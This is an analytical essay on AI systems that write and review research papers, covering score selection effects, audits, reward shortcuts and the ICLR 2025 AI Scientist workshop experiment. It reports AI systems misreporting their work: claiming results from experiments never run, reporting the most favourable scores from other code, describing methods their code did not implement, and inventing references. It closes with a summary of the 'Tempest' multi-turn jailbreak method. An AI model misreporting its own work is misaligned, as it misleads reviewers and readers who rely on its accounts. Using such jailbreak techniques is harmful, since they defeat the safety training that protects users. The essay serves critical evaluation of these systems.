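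Selection may account for part of the gain, even the held-out gain, because Vats and colleagues compare each original paper with its best revision. The highest-scoring of five equally good revisions will look better than the average one by chance. If Stanford Reviewer's scores had a random error of 0.3 points, for example, picking the highest of five would add about 0.35 points, more than half of the measured gain. But the held-out reviewer also gave higher average scores to later versions, so selection can't explain the whole gain.

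As a control, Vats and colleagues had the system revise its papers without reviews, using the same fixed prompt in every round. Scores rose much less than with reviews, but only the guiding reviewer scored these versions. The comparison therefore can't separate better research from a better fit to that reviewer's preferences. Running Stanford Reviewer on the control papers would have helped to distinguish the two.

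*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo, presents a system of the same name that starts from the problem and code of an accepted paper and tries to beat the paper's method. An AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, scores each draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, the system plans and runs experiments that answer the criticisms, then rewrites the paper. Another agent acts as the area chair and can send the project back for changes to the method itself. Each attempt takes two to three days and costs about $3,765.

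The system produced papers for 86 of 107 problems. Their reported improvements over the human methods averaged 25.2%, with a median of 7.7%. The 86 papers received an average score of 7.5 from ScholarPeer and 5.7 from Stanford Reviewer.

The figures in the table come from 49 of these papers. Two rounds of revision raised ScholarPeer's average score by 2.4 points and Stanford Reviewer's by 0.1. Nam and colleagues argue that the benefits carry over to Stanford Reviewer, because it would accept 24 of the 49 first drafts, 36 after one round and 34 after two. The first round probably helped some papers near the acceptance threshold. In the second round, ScholarPeer's acceptances rose from 39 to 46 while Stanford Reviewer's fell by two, so the later gains look specific to ScholarPeer.

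Whether ScientistTwo's papers outscore human papers also depends on the reviewer. The human papers behind those problems were spotlights at ICML 2026, a tier above ordinary acceptance. On average, ScholarPeer scored ScientistTwo's papers higher than the human papers (7.6 against 6.9), while Stanford Reviewer scored them lower (5.7 against 6.1). ScientistTwo's averages cover only the 49 of 64 problems on which it succeeded.

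More of the gain carried over to the held-out reviewer for AppliedScientist than for ScientistTwo. AppliedScientist's result includes the extra gain from picking each paper's best version. Its first round also used criticisms from human reviewers, so some of the improvement in the held-out reviewer's scores may have come from human advice.

Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced human reviewers to compare 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers. The reviewers rated them equal overall, at 3.0 on a scale where 5 most favours ScientistTwo. They preferred its choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and very slightly preferred the human papers' methods (2.9). These ratings are better evidence of quality than either AI score. But the system started from problems that human researchers had chosen and conferences had found worth publishing, so the comparison doesn't test whether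 it can find such problems itself.

### Checking facts instead of opinions

An audit of a paper's code and references can catch faults that a review score misses. Nam and colleagues use four checks from *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an earlier research system. Their audit reruns the code to see whether it reproduces the reported results, looks for violations of the task's rules, checks that the references exist, and compares the method in the paper with the code.

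They ran the audit with and without three agents that correct such problems before a paper is finished.

| Check | Without the correcting agents | With the correcting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code reproduces the reported results | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |
| Code breaks the task's rules | 1 of 50 papers | 0 of 49 papers |
| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Method in the paper matches the code | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |

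Without the agents, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from their code, a mismatch that a reviewer who read only the text could hardly have noticed.

The correcting agents target the same faults that the audit measures, so the perfect results aren't a held-out test either. This matters more for checking that the code matches the method, which takes some judgment, than for checking references, because a system can't make an invented paper exist by phrasing the citation well. Code can also reproduce a wrong result exactly. If test data leaks into training, for example, it will leak again when an auditor reruns the program.

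*ScientistOne* applied the same audit to papers from the template-free AI Scientist. Only 5 of 12 papers passed the check on reported results. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had seen scores from every stage of the experiments and reported the most favourable one, which came from different code than the final solution. This is the same selection effect within a single paper. All 159 references in the system's papers were real, so passing one check is weak evidence of passing the others.

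*FactReview* (2026) builds similar checks into reviewing. It runs code to test a paper's claims and links its comments to the evidence. It is meant to support human reviewers rather than replace them.

Many acceptance criteria have no such checks. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sort ten common review criteria by how well a reviewer can verify them when a conference decides. They consider only completeness of reporting relatively reliable. In their view, soundness and reproducibility can be partly checked at that point, but novelty and significance can't be. They argue that AI reviewers inherit this problem because developers train and test them on human judgments.

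AppliedScientist's results show a similar divide. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. Vats and colleagues checked whether the reviewer had invented its remaining objections. Fourteen of the 17 cited specific earlier work, and all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objection. So the guiding reviewer, at least, did not easily drop well-founded objections.

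This limits what revision can achieve. When Vats and colleagues had a language model classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, execution alone accounted for 48% of the rejections, the idea alone for 35% and both for 17%. So about half of rejected papers would need a better idea, and some of those would need better execution too. If a system's revisions push nearly every paper over the acceptance threshold without changing the ideas, its reviewer's scores are probably too high. Counting each paper's best revision, the number of AppliedScientist's 30 papers that scored at least 6 rose from 12 to 30 with the reviewer that guided the revisions, and from 3 to 19 with Stanford Reviewer.

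### Training on a reviewer's scores

Revision affects one paper at a time, but training changes how a model writes all its later papers. CycleResearcher, a system from 2025, is trained using scores from a companion model called CycleReviewer. CycleReviewer scores generated papers, and the scores are used to form pairs of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring paper. Training then makes CycleResearcher more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring paper, and the process repeats. According to Vats and colleagues, CycleResearcher doesn't run new experiments as it refines its papers, so it can raise its score only by changing what it writes.

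Outside reviewers gave CycleResearcher's papers low scores. When Nam and colleagues tested six of its public papers, ScholarPeer gave every one a 1 and Stanford Reviewer gave them an average of 2.8. Three public papers by the template-free AI Scientist, which doesn't train on review scores, averaged 2.0 from ScholarPeer and 2.5 from Stanford Reviewer. These samples are tiny and the systems differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the scores how much the training helped or hurt. Still, training a writer on a reviewer's scores hasn't been enough to earn high scores from other reviewers.

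Researchers also train the reviewers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the higher-rewarded ones more likely. One reviewer, Remor, gets rewards for criticism, relevance and practical suggestions, to discourage shallow reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards a reviewer for completing every part of the review, showing technical depth, tying criticisms to the paper's content, and matching the average human score. Another language model judges the depth and the ties to the content, so a writing model trained on this reviewer's scores would learn partly from one AI's ratings of another AI's reviews.

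Developers have to guard against shortcuts in these rewards too. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) rewards a reviewer for looking up evidence, but limits the reward so that the model can't earn it by searching endlessly and never writing the review. A simpler reward for citations gives a review +1 if the citations in its text exactly match its reference list and −1 otherwise. This discourages sloppy references, but a model could still earn the point with a matching list of irrelevant papers.

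Training both models also makes it harder to know whether the papers are improving. If the reviewer learns only from papers written by humans, its training never corrects it for overrating papers with faults specific to the writing model. Developers could have people score a sample of new papers after each round and add those scores to the reviewer's training. They would also need to keep a fixed version of the reviewer for comparison. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* warns against treating AI review scores as stable measures of quality, because they can change when the model does, and calls for version control.

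Systems that aim for a good result don't always misrepresent their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two research projects by AI agents. Its researchers read the agents' code and the models' raw output and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The papers had more ordinary problems. For example, both exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. But two projects are too few to show how agents would behave after thousands of rounds of training on a score.

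### Good comments and correct verdicts

The best results for AI reviewers concern their comments. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts. The human reviews were unusually good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they got as high or very high in quality.

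Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews. In one version it had only the anonymous manuscript and the instructions for human reviewers, and in the other it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 compared unlabelled AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every measure, cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often. To check whether GPT-5.5 simply favored AI prose, King and Worthington also had it judge human reviews rewritten in the style of the AI reviews.

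King and Worthington's result is strong evidence about comments, but they couldn't compare verdicts because the service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a journal or meets a particular standard. They also didn't measure whether the comments led to better papers. Other comparisons they cite have given mixed results. In one, on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

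*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The system generated one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate steps, and could run code and search the web.

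In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were rated worse for exaggerating minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

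The AI reviews at AAAI-26 deliberately contained no scores or recommendations, so the conference tested AI comments while people made the decisions. Respondents chose whether to take part, and they judged how accurate and useful the reviews seemed. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers and found that their system detected more of them than a simple prompt did. This is closer to a test of correctness, but only for the kinds of errors they planted.

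Kim and colleagues also studied reviewers' comments, by having scientists rate individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They found that a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, about the same as another human reviewer (25.8%), and that no human had made 26% of the AI reviewers' points. But they told the AI reviewers to make at most five points per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer that makes only its strongest points will have a higher average rating, so part of the AI reviewers' lead may come from this limit.

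A pipeline that uses a reviewer's comments to find weaknesses can benefit even if the overall score is unreliable, because it can check each criticism and ignore the wrong ones. But a pipeline that stops revising at a score of 8, or keeps the highest-scoring of 100 papers, relies on the score itself.

Direct tests of accept-or-reject decisions are less encouraging. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of reviewing ICLR papers with language models. At the conference's actual acceptance rate, only one method was more accurate than rejecting every paper, by 0.3 percentage points. The best method had a Cohen's kappa of 0.112, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The Automated Reviewer's error rates on ICLR papers imply a kappa of about 0.3, so results vary considerably between reviewers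 and test sets.

Using several AI models doesn't solve the problem. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The models' combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is close to the number of reviewers a conference paper normally gets, but well short of eight. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings.

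Wei and colleagues then had nine AI models act as area chairs. For one paper that its conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human reviews. Across the study, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews and on 5.8% when given human reviews.

Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews, so a model that reads them gets a strong hint about the outcome. The conference may also have been wrong about some of the papers. But the eight AI reviewers together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and an area chair can't weigh a weakness that no review mentions. They still covered more than half, whereas in the study by Kim and colleagues one human reviewer raised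 only about a quarter of another's points.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI area chairs follow the reviews too readily. They paired each of 118 ICLR papers with clear outcomes with four reviews: three vague ones arguing against the conference's actual decision and one specific one supporting it. An AI area chair made a recommendation, and a second AI agent made the final decision. Both could read the full paper. The final decision followed the vague majority for 48% of papers on average, ranging from 20% to 71% depending on the model.

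Models also disagreed with the conference fairly often when they read only the paper. The vague reviews raised this rate by an average of 17 percentage points, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and a 47-point increase for GLM-5.3. Removing the scores from the reviews made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the text. When Xie and colleagues told the final decision-maker to judge independently and overrule recommendations that only counted votes, the average rate fell from 48% to 28%.

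The Automated Reviewer's area-chair step has less protection against this because it is not given the paper. If a pipeline revised its papers to raise this reviewer's score, any weakness missed in all five reviews could remain through every round of revision.

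## The ICLR 2025 workshop experiment

Early in 2025, independent human reviewers judged three papers written by the template-free AI Scientist. Its developers later published all three manuscripts with their own comments, excerpts from the code and most of the reviews. Readers can compare what the reviewers praised with what the system did.

### Permission and protocol

Before submitting anything, the team got permission from the leadership of ICLR and the organisers of the ICBINB workshop. It also got approval from an ethics board at the University of British Columbia, since the reviewers would be human subjects. Sakana AI chose ICBINB for its broad scope, and agreed with the organisers to submit three papers so as not to overburden the reviewers. The team submitted to no other venue, so there were no undisclosed failures elsewhere.

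The organisers told the reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them decline to review any that might be. According to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), the reviewers learned about the experiment itself only after they had finished. The warning could have lowered the scores if it made reviewers look harder for typical machine errors, or raised them if the people most hostile to AI-written papers opted out. In the seven reviews that the team published, no reviewer raises the question of who wrote the paper.

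Before submission, the team also arranged to withdraw the papers after review, whatever their scores. The team didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on how to disclose and judge it. The papers never appeared on OpenReview's public pages.

The system that wrote these papers used older models than the *Nature* article lists. Yamada and colleagues report that it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code and GPT-4o to give feedback on the experiments. Claude Sonnet 4, which later replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet for coding, came out after the workshop's reviews.

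### From 161 ideas to three papers

The system generated two batches of ideas. For the first, its prompt contained the workshop's theme, and it proposed 25 ideas in core machine learning. The team then changed the prompt to favour practical fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and got 136 more. Lu and colleagues give the numbers for each later stage:

| Paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiments | Write-ups |
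|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

People picked one idea for each paper, then one experiment and one write-up. The 2025 report had described a smaller pool, with about twenty ideas per batch and one manuscript per run. Those figures conflict with the 136 ideas in the second batch and the 24 write-ups from 8 experiments, so readers of the 2025 report would have underestimated how much the team had to choose from.

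The team applied three filters:

- **Idea alignment.** Did the research question fit the workshop's call for papers, and could current language models realistically carry it out?
- **Experimental execution.** Did the code run without errors, did the experiment reflect the hypothesis, and had the system produced at least one working result in each of its first two stages?
- **Paper polish.** Were there missing citations, broken or duplicated figures, unclear legends or too many pages?

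In the *Nature* article, these filters are mostly checks that a paper is on topic, working and properly formatted, but the accounts from 2025 also mention quality. Sakana AI wrote in its blog post that the team submitted the papers "we thought were the top 3", taking diversity and quality into account. Yamada and colleagues chose ideas partly for their potential interest, and manuscripts for their coherence and scientific quality. The three papers were therefore the ones the team thought were best, not a random sample of papers that met a minimum standard.

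The filters also let through faults they were meant to catch. Two of the three submissions still had question marks in place of citations, and one of those also repeated figures in its appendix. Perhaps the other write-ups on the same ideas were worse, or the team checked the manuscripts less closely than one would expect from the list.

Lu and colleagues argue that filtering only saved money, and that running every idea to the end would have produced the same three papers along with many poorer ones. This is a good reply to the suspicion that people wrote or edited the papers, which they deny. But people still judged which ideas were feasible and which code worked as intended, and that is part of a researcher's work. For the pest paper, the team also downloaded a dataset by hand, cut it to a tenth of its size to save time, and picked an idea that suited it.

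The 2025 report compares the final choice to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Its stated aim was to find out whether the system could produce "at least one paper" that survives peer review, not how often it would. One success in three submissions is not the system's success rate, because the other 34 write-ups were never submitted for review.

The successful paper also had the most drafts to choose from, 24 compared with 7 and 6. If drafts varied independently in quality and the team could always spot the best one, the best of 24 would be, on average, 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 7 would be 1.35 above. Drafts of the same experiment have much in common, so the real advantage was probably smaller. Three papers are too few to tell whether the extra drafts were why it was successful.

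Selection also affects the cost. Jeff Clune, who led the project at the University of British Columbia, estimated in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that the paper took up to 15 hours and about $140 to produce. If each of the 30 experiments cost that much, the three submissions cost around $4,200, not counting the time people spent reading the results.

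### The scores

| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Average | Team's score as a workshop paper | Team's score as a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Label noise | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |

All scores are out of 10. The team published two reviews of the label-noise paper, and there may have been a third.

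The first paper's average score of 6.33 put it in about the top 45% of submissions, or roughly 19th out of 43. The workshop accepted 70%, which would be about 30 papers, so this one was some way above the cutoff. The other two were below it.

The team withdrew the paper, so the organisers never wrote the meta-review that would have decided whether to accept it. Sakana AI acknowledged this in a footnote to its 2025 blog post, which defined passing peer review as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and added that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. A few weeks later, Yamada and colleagues wrote that it would have been accepted if a human had written it. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues report that the organisers said they would "in all likelihood" have accepted it, but elsewhere the article simply calls the paper accepted. The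 organisers' judgement is easy to believe given the paper's rank, but they never formally accepted it.

The team's reviewers agreed with the workshop about which paper was best. They called it a borderline accept for a workshop and a borderline reject for a conference, and concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main ICLR conference. Clune told Scientific American that the papers were "okay but not great".

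The team's scores for the other two papers are surprisingly low, given that it chose to submit them. A 3 on its scale means "reject" even by workshop standards, although the blog post suggests that all three papers might qualify for a workshop. The team may have read the papers more critically when reviewing them than when selecting them. It also gave the label-noise and pest papers the same marks for the same reasons, word for word, so at least one of those assessments looks hasty.

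### The paper above the threshold

"Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization" is about compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. A child who knows the digits and understands addition can work out 7 + 5 without having seen that sum. Neural networks often struggle with new combinations, even when they have seen all the parts.

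The paper tests whether a change to training can help an LSTM evaluate arithmetic expressions such as "3+4". An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, here the characters of the expression. It turns each character into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that character, and then updates its hidden state, another list of numbers, which acts as a memory of what it has read so far. After the last character, it outputs a number as its answer.

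Training normally reduces only the error in the answers. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes from one step to the next:

total loss = error in the answers + λ × penalty

penalty = average of ‖*h*(*t* + 1) − *h*(*t*)‖² over the sequence

In the paper, *h*(*t*) is the hidden state after character *t*, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty was meant to make the network's memory change gradually, so that it would build up an expression's meaning from its parts. The system trained the network on 1,000 random expressions and tested it on 200 others, which the paper describes as unseen. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value.

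The penalty didn't improve accuracy. Without it, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. Larger values of λ reduced the step-to-step changes, as intended, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. The network also did worse when the expressions involved more operators, with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that the penalty may conflict with the main goal of getting the answers right.

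The system had planned a much larger study that included two standard tests of compositional generalisation, SCAN and COGS, as well as translation and the conversion of questions into database queries. None of these made it into the paper. The negative result suited ICBINB's theme, and Sakana AI defends the choice of venue by arguing that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes.

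### What the reviewers wrote

Two of the paper's three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. The third didn't respond to the request.

The reviewer who gave the paper a 7, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, found the idea interesting and liked the comparison with an unpenalised network. The reviewer singled out the finding about operators as important because it suggests that a different type of network might help more than a penalty. The main criticism was that the paper gives little reason to expect the penalty to work. The reviewer also wanted to see a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and a clearer link between the penalty and the experiments on operators.

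The other published review is two paragraphs long, with a score of 6. The reviewer praised the paper as a good fit for the workshop and asked for experiments on other tasks. They reported a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means they may well have misunderstood key parts of the work. The outcome didn't depend on this review, since the other two scores average 6.5.

These reviews are reasonable responses to the manuscript. Both reviewers took its description of the experiments at face value, as reviewers usually do.

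### What the team found in the code

When the team compared the paper with the code, it found that the system had run a different experiment from the one described.

| Fault | Could a reader see it in the paper? | In the two published reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason why the penalty should help | Yes | Yes |
| Only short, artificial expressions | Yes | Partly, in requests for other tasks |
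| LSTM credited to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) | Yes | No |
| A version with an attention mechanism did far better than the text admits | Yes, in an appendix plot | No |
| Penalty applied to the embeddings, not the hidden state | No | No |
| Test expressions also in the training data | Not directly | No |

The last two faults are the most serious. The code calculates the penalty from the embeddings, but the text and the formula lead readers to think it uses the LSTM's hidden state. The reviewer who gave a 7 repeats the paper's version, describing the method as "squeezing" the hidden state.

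This difference changes what the experiment tests. A character's embedding is the same wherever it appears, so it contains no information about the characters before it. For "3+4", the penalty pushes the embeddings of "3" and "4" towards the embedding of "+". The penalty would be smallest if every character had the same embedding, but then the network couldn't distinguish one expression from another. The network can partly compensate by amplifying small differences between embeddings, but there is little reason to expect the penalty to help it combine parts of an expression. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the method in the paper's formula. This kind of mistake is especially hard to notice at a workshop for negative results, because an idea that was never properly tested can produce the same plots as one that failed.

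The overlap between training and test data is even more damaging. Each expression in the code the team printed has two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator, which gives only 81 possible expressions per operator. The system drew the training and test sets at random from this pool and didn't remove duplicates. The team recreated the data ten times, using addition and multiplication, and reported that on average about 57% of the test set was also in the training set.

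The real overlap was probably close to 100%. With two operators there are 162 possible expressions, and the chance that a given one appears among 1,000 random training examples is

1 − (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

The figure of 57% probably comes from counting each repeated test expression only once. Among 200 random draws from 162 expressions, one would expect about

162 × (1 − (161/162)²⁰⁰) ≈ 115

different ones, and 115 out of 200 is 57%. Even with all four operators, about 95% of the test expressions would also appear in training.

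So the network was tested almost entirely on expressions it had seen in training. Its 84% accuracy measures how well it learned those, not whether the penalty helps with new combinations, which is the question in the paper's title. The text gives the impression that the expressions are longer and even nested, which would leave plenty of unseen combinations, though a suspicious reader could perhaps have worked out the overlap from the examples and the size of the training set. In the printed code, each expression has a single operator, and greater "operator complexity" only means that this operator comes from a longer list. The finding that one reviewer considered important is therefore narrower than it sounds.

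Reviewers could have found the attention result in the appendix, though the workshop didn't require them to read appendices. Attention lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. According to the appendix text, adding it made little difference to accuracy, but the plot beside the text shows 100% accuracy with attention. The team reran both versions and got 100% with attention and 85% without. With the numbers 10 to 19 instead of single digits, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and 0% without.

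Lu and colleagues write that the overlap "could affect the reliability of the results", but they still consider the paper a borderline accept for a workshop. This seems generous, because a human author who found both faults after submission would probably have to withdraw the paper or rerun the experiments.

### The two papers below the threshold

"Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning" examines how wrong labels in the training data affect an image classifier's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, should be right about 90% of the time. The paper compares random labelling errors with systematic ones, where the wrong labels follow a pattern, and reports that systematic errors harm calibration more.

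The team considered the question worthwhile, but the paper reports several results that don't exist. It concludes that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence, helps only a little, but the system wrote the code for it and never ran it. The team suspects that the language model writing the paper assumed from the plan and the unused code that the experiment had been run. The text also gives a confidence error of 0.35 where the plot shows about 0.24, and 100 rounds of training where the code used 20 or 30. It describes one set of diagrams as "not shown due to space constraints", although the system had generated such diagrams during the experiments.

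Both reviewers gave this paper a 3, with confidences of 5 and 4. One couldn't connect the claims in the abstract with the experiments. The other noted the missing references and unreadable figures and described the paper as in "late draft status". This reviewer also wrote that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, but did not say that nobody had tested it.

"Real-world Challenges in Pest Detection using Deep Learning" trains a classifier to recognise crop pests and diseases in photographs. It blurs and shifts the test images and changes their brightness to imitate conditions in the field. The system also trained a separate model on each of three other datasets, which contained satellite images, medical images and photographs of everyday objects. The paper calls this "multi-dataset training", but because the models were separate, the results have little to do with pests. An earlier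 version of the code trained one model on all three datasets, but it crashed, and the system went on with a simpler version that ran. The paper gives the size of the full pest dataset, 25,126 images, although the system had only about a tenth of them.

The reviewers disagreed widely about the pest paper. One gave it a 3 and found the meaning of "multi-dataset training" unclear, since the datasets have different numbers of categories. Another gave it a 4 and objected in detail to how it measured robustness. The third gave it a 7, as high as any score the successful paper received, and accepted the claim about multi-dataset training without question. The pest paper would also have passed if all three reviewers had scored it that high.

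The three papers differed more in presentation than in the reliability of their experiments. The two unsuccessful papers had visible gaps, such as missing citations and results without a figure, and the reviewers did well at catching the faults they could see. The successful paper was tidier and more modest in its claims, and its worst faults were in the code.

### The Automated Reviewer's verdicts

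The published selection criteria don't mention the Automated Reviewer, so it apparently played no part in choosing the three papers. Lu and colleagues report that it rejected all three when given its standard prompt, which specifies the standards of a top conference. After they adapted the prompt for a workshop, it accepted one, the paper that scored 6.33.

The first result matches the team's view that none of the papers belonged at the main conference. It is also mildly reassuring, because the reviewer wrongly accepted 45% to 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. If it accepted weak AI papers at the same rate, it would reject all three only 11% to 17% of the time.

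The second result almost certainly came after the workshop scores were known, rather than predicting them. The supplement doesn't date the change of prompt, but the reviewer it describes runs on o4-mini, which OpenAI released in mid-April 2025, after Sakana AI had announced the scores. The report by Yamada and colleagues from that April includes the team's reviews and the workshop's, but no automated ones. The team could have tried something similar earlier with an older model, but it hasn't published any such result. The people who adapted the prompt therefore most likely knew which paper was supposed to pass.

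Readers can't tell whether the team tuned the prompt to get the right answer, because the supplement doesn't include the new wording, the scores or the number of versions they tried. The ablation study showed that a more lenient prompt mainly lowers the reviewer's threshold. If the team relaxed the prompt until one paper passed, the experiment tested only whether the reviewer ranked the right paper first, which would happen by chance one time in three.

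The right answer wasn't hard to find, either. The Automated Reviewer reads the text of the PDF, which has question marks in place of citations in two of the three papers, so a reviewer could choose the third without judging any of the research. The Automated Reviewer couldn't have found the misplaced penalty, because it doesn't see the code.

The team could easily have set up a better test by adapting the prompt using papers and decisions from earlier workshops, then recording the reviewer's verdicts on the three papers before the human reviews arrived. Getting all three right would still have been weak evidence, since the chance of doing so by coin toss is one in eight. With the organisers' permission, the team could also have run the reviewer on the other 40 submissions to check whether its standard for acceptance matched the workshop's.

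## Other AI-written papers at conferences and journals

Two startups also got AI-written papers through peer review in 2025. ICLR workshops accepted papers by Autoscience Institute's system, Carl, and Intology's system, Zochi. A main conference later accepted another paper by Zochi. That autumn, the Agents4Science conference took only papers with an AI system as the main author.

| System | Venue | How selective it was | Papers sent | Accepted | What people did |
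|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | ICLR 2025 workshops, Tiny Papers track | Lower bar than most workshop tracks | 4 | 3 | Wrote related-work sections, polished the language, edited citations and formatting |
| Carl | ICLR 2025 workshop, full-length paper | Such workshops accept about 60–70% | At least 1 | 1 | Edited citations and formatting |
| Zochi | ACL 2025, main conference | Accepted about 20% | 1 | 1 | Chose the field, made figures, checked results and code, fixed formatting, answered the reviewers |
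| Many systems | Agents4Science 2025 | Accepted 19% of complete papers | 253 | 48 | From nothing to a large share of the work |

### Carl at the ICLR workshops

AI News's *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) announced Carl's acceptances in early March and described human involvement as minimal. Autoscience later withdrew the papers from the workshops. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) is more cautious and mentions "varying levels of human input". It also reports that the reviewers did not know Carl was an AI system, whereas the ICBINB organisers had warned their reviewers that some submissions were AI-generated.

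The most detailed list of what people contributed to the papers comes from a competitor, Sakana AI. In a footnote to its announcement, it quotes a technical report by "another group" with papers in the Tiny Papers track, evidently Autoscience. According to the footnote, people wrote the related-work sections, polished the final language and edited the citations and formatting by hand. Sakana AI adds that the track was meant to be inclusive, and that the organisers accepted the papers even though the reviewers, on average, recommended rejecting them. Sakana AI wanted to be first, so it had a reason to stress these differences. But it quotes the other group's own report and points to reviews that the group had published, so readers could check its claims.

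Buntz (2025) reports Autoscience's own comparison with The AI Scientist in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically…*. Autoscience pointed out that Carl had three of four papers accepted and The AI Scientist one of three, that Carl's papers had gone through meta-review, and that they were submitted to standard workshops instead of one for negative results. The point about meta-review is fair, since the ICBINB organisers never made a final decision on Sakana AI's paper. The acceptance rates mean very little. If four of these seven papers were going to be accepted and luck alone decided which, Carl would get at least three of the four acceptances 37% of the time. The two companies' papers also weren't held to the same standard.

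By late April, an ICLR workshop had also accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. "Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations" trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values, to predict from the first tokens (words or pieces of words) whether the model will refuse a request. It reports 93.1% accuracy, though how impressive that is depends on what share of the test requests the model refused. Autoscience said people had edited only the citations and formatting.

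Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. If that was already true when it chose papers for the workshops, it selected its submissions from a larger pool of unknown size. Cowan also said that peer review of the papers builds credibility for the company's systems, and that he hadn't yet seen a fully automated peer review system he trusted. The acceptances also had commercial value. Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, introduces the company with its claim that Carl was the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

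### Zochi at a main conference

Intology's first acceptances were also at ICLR 2025 workshops. *AI-authored papers*, a post on the forum of the reviewing service CSPaper, lists two papers, one on the CS-ReFT method and one called "Siege". Zochi then expanded "Siege" into "Tempest" for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology.

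Acceptance there was much more competitive. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about 20%. It accepted another 1,392 for *Findings*, a companion publication. Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper* reports a meta-review score of 4 for the paper and places it in the top 8.2% of submissions, so it apparently wasn't borderline.

"Tempest" presents a method for jailbreaking language models, which means getting them to produce content that their safety training should make them refuse. The method holds a conversation with the model and tries several versions of each message in parallel. It tracks where the model has partly complied, builds on those responses, and shares what works between the parallel conversations. The paper reports success rates of 100% against GPT-3.5-turbo and 97% against GPT-4, with fewer queries than earlier methods.

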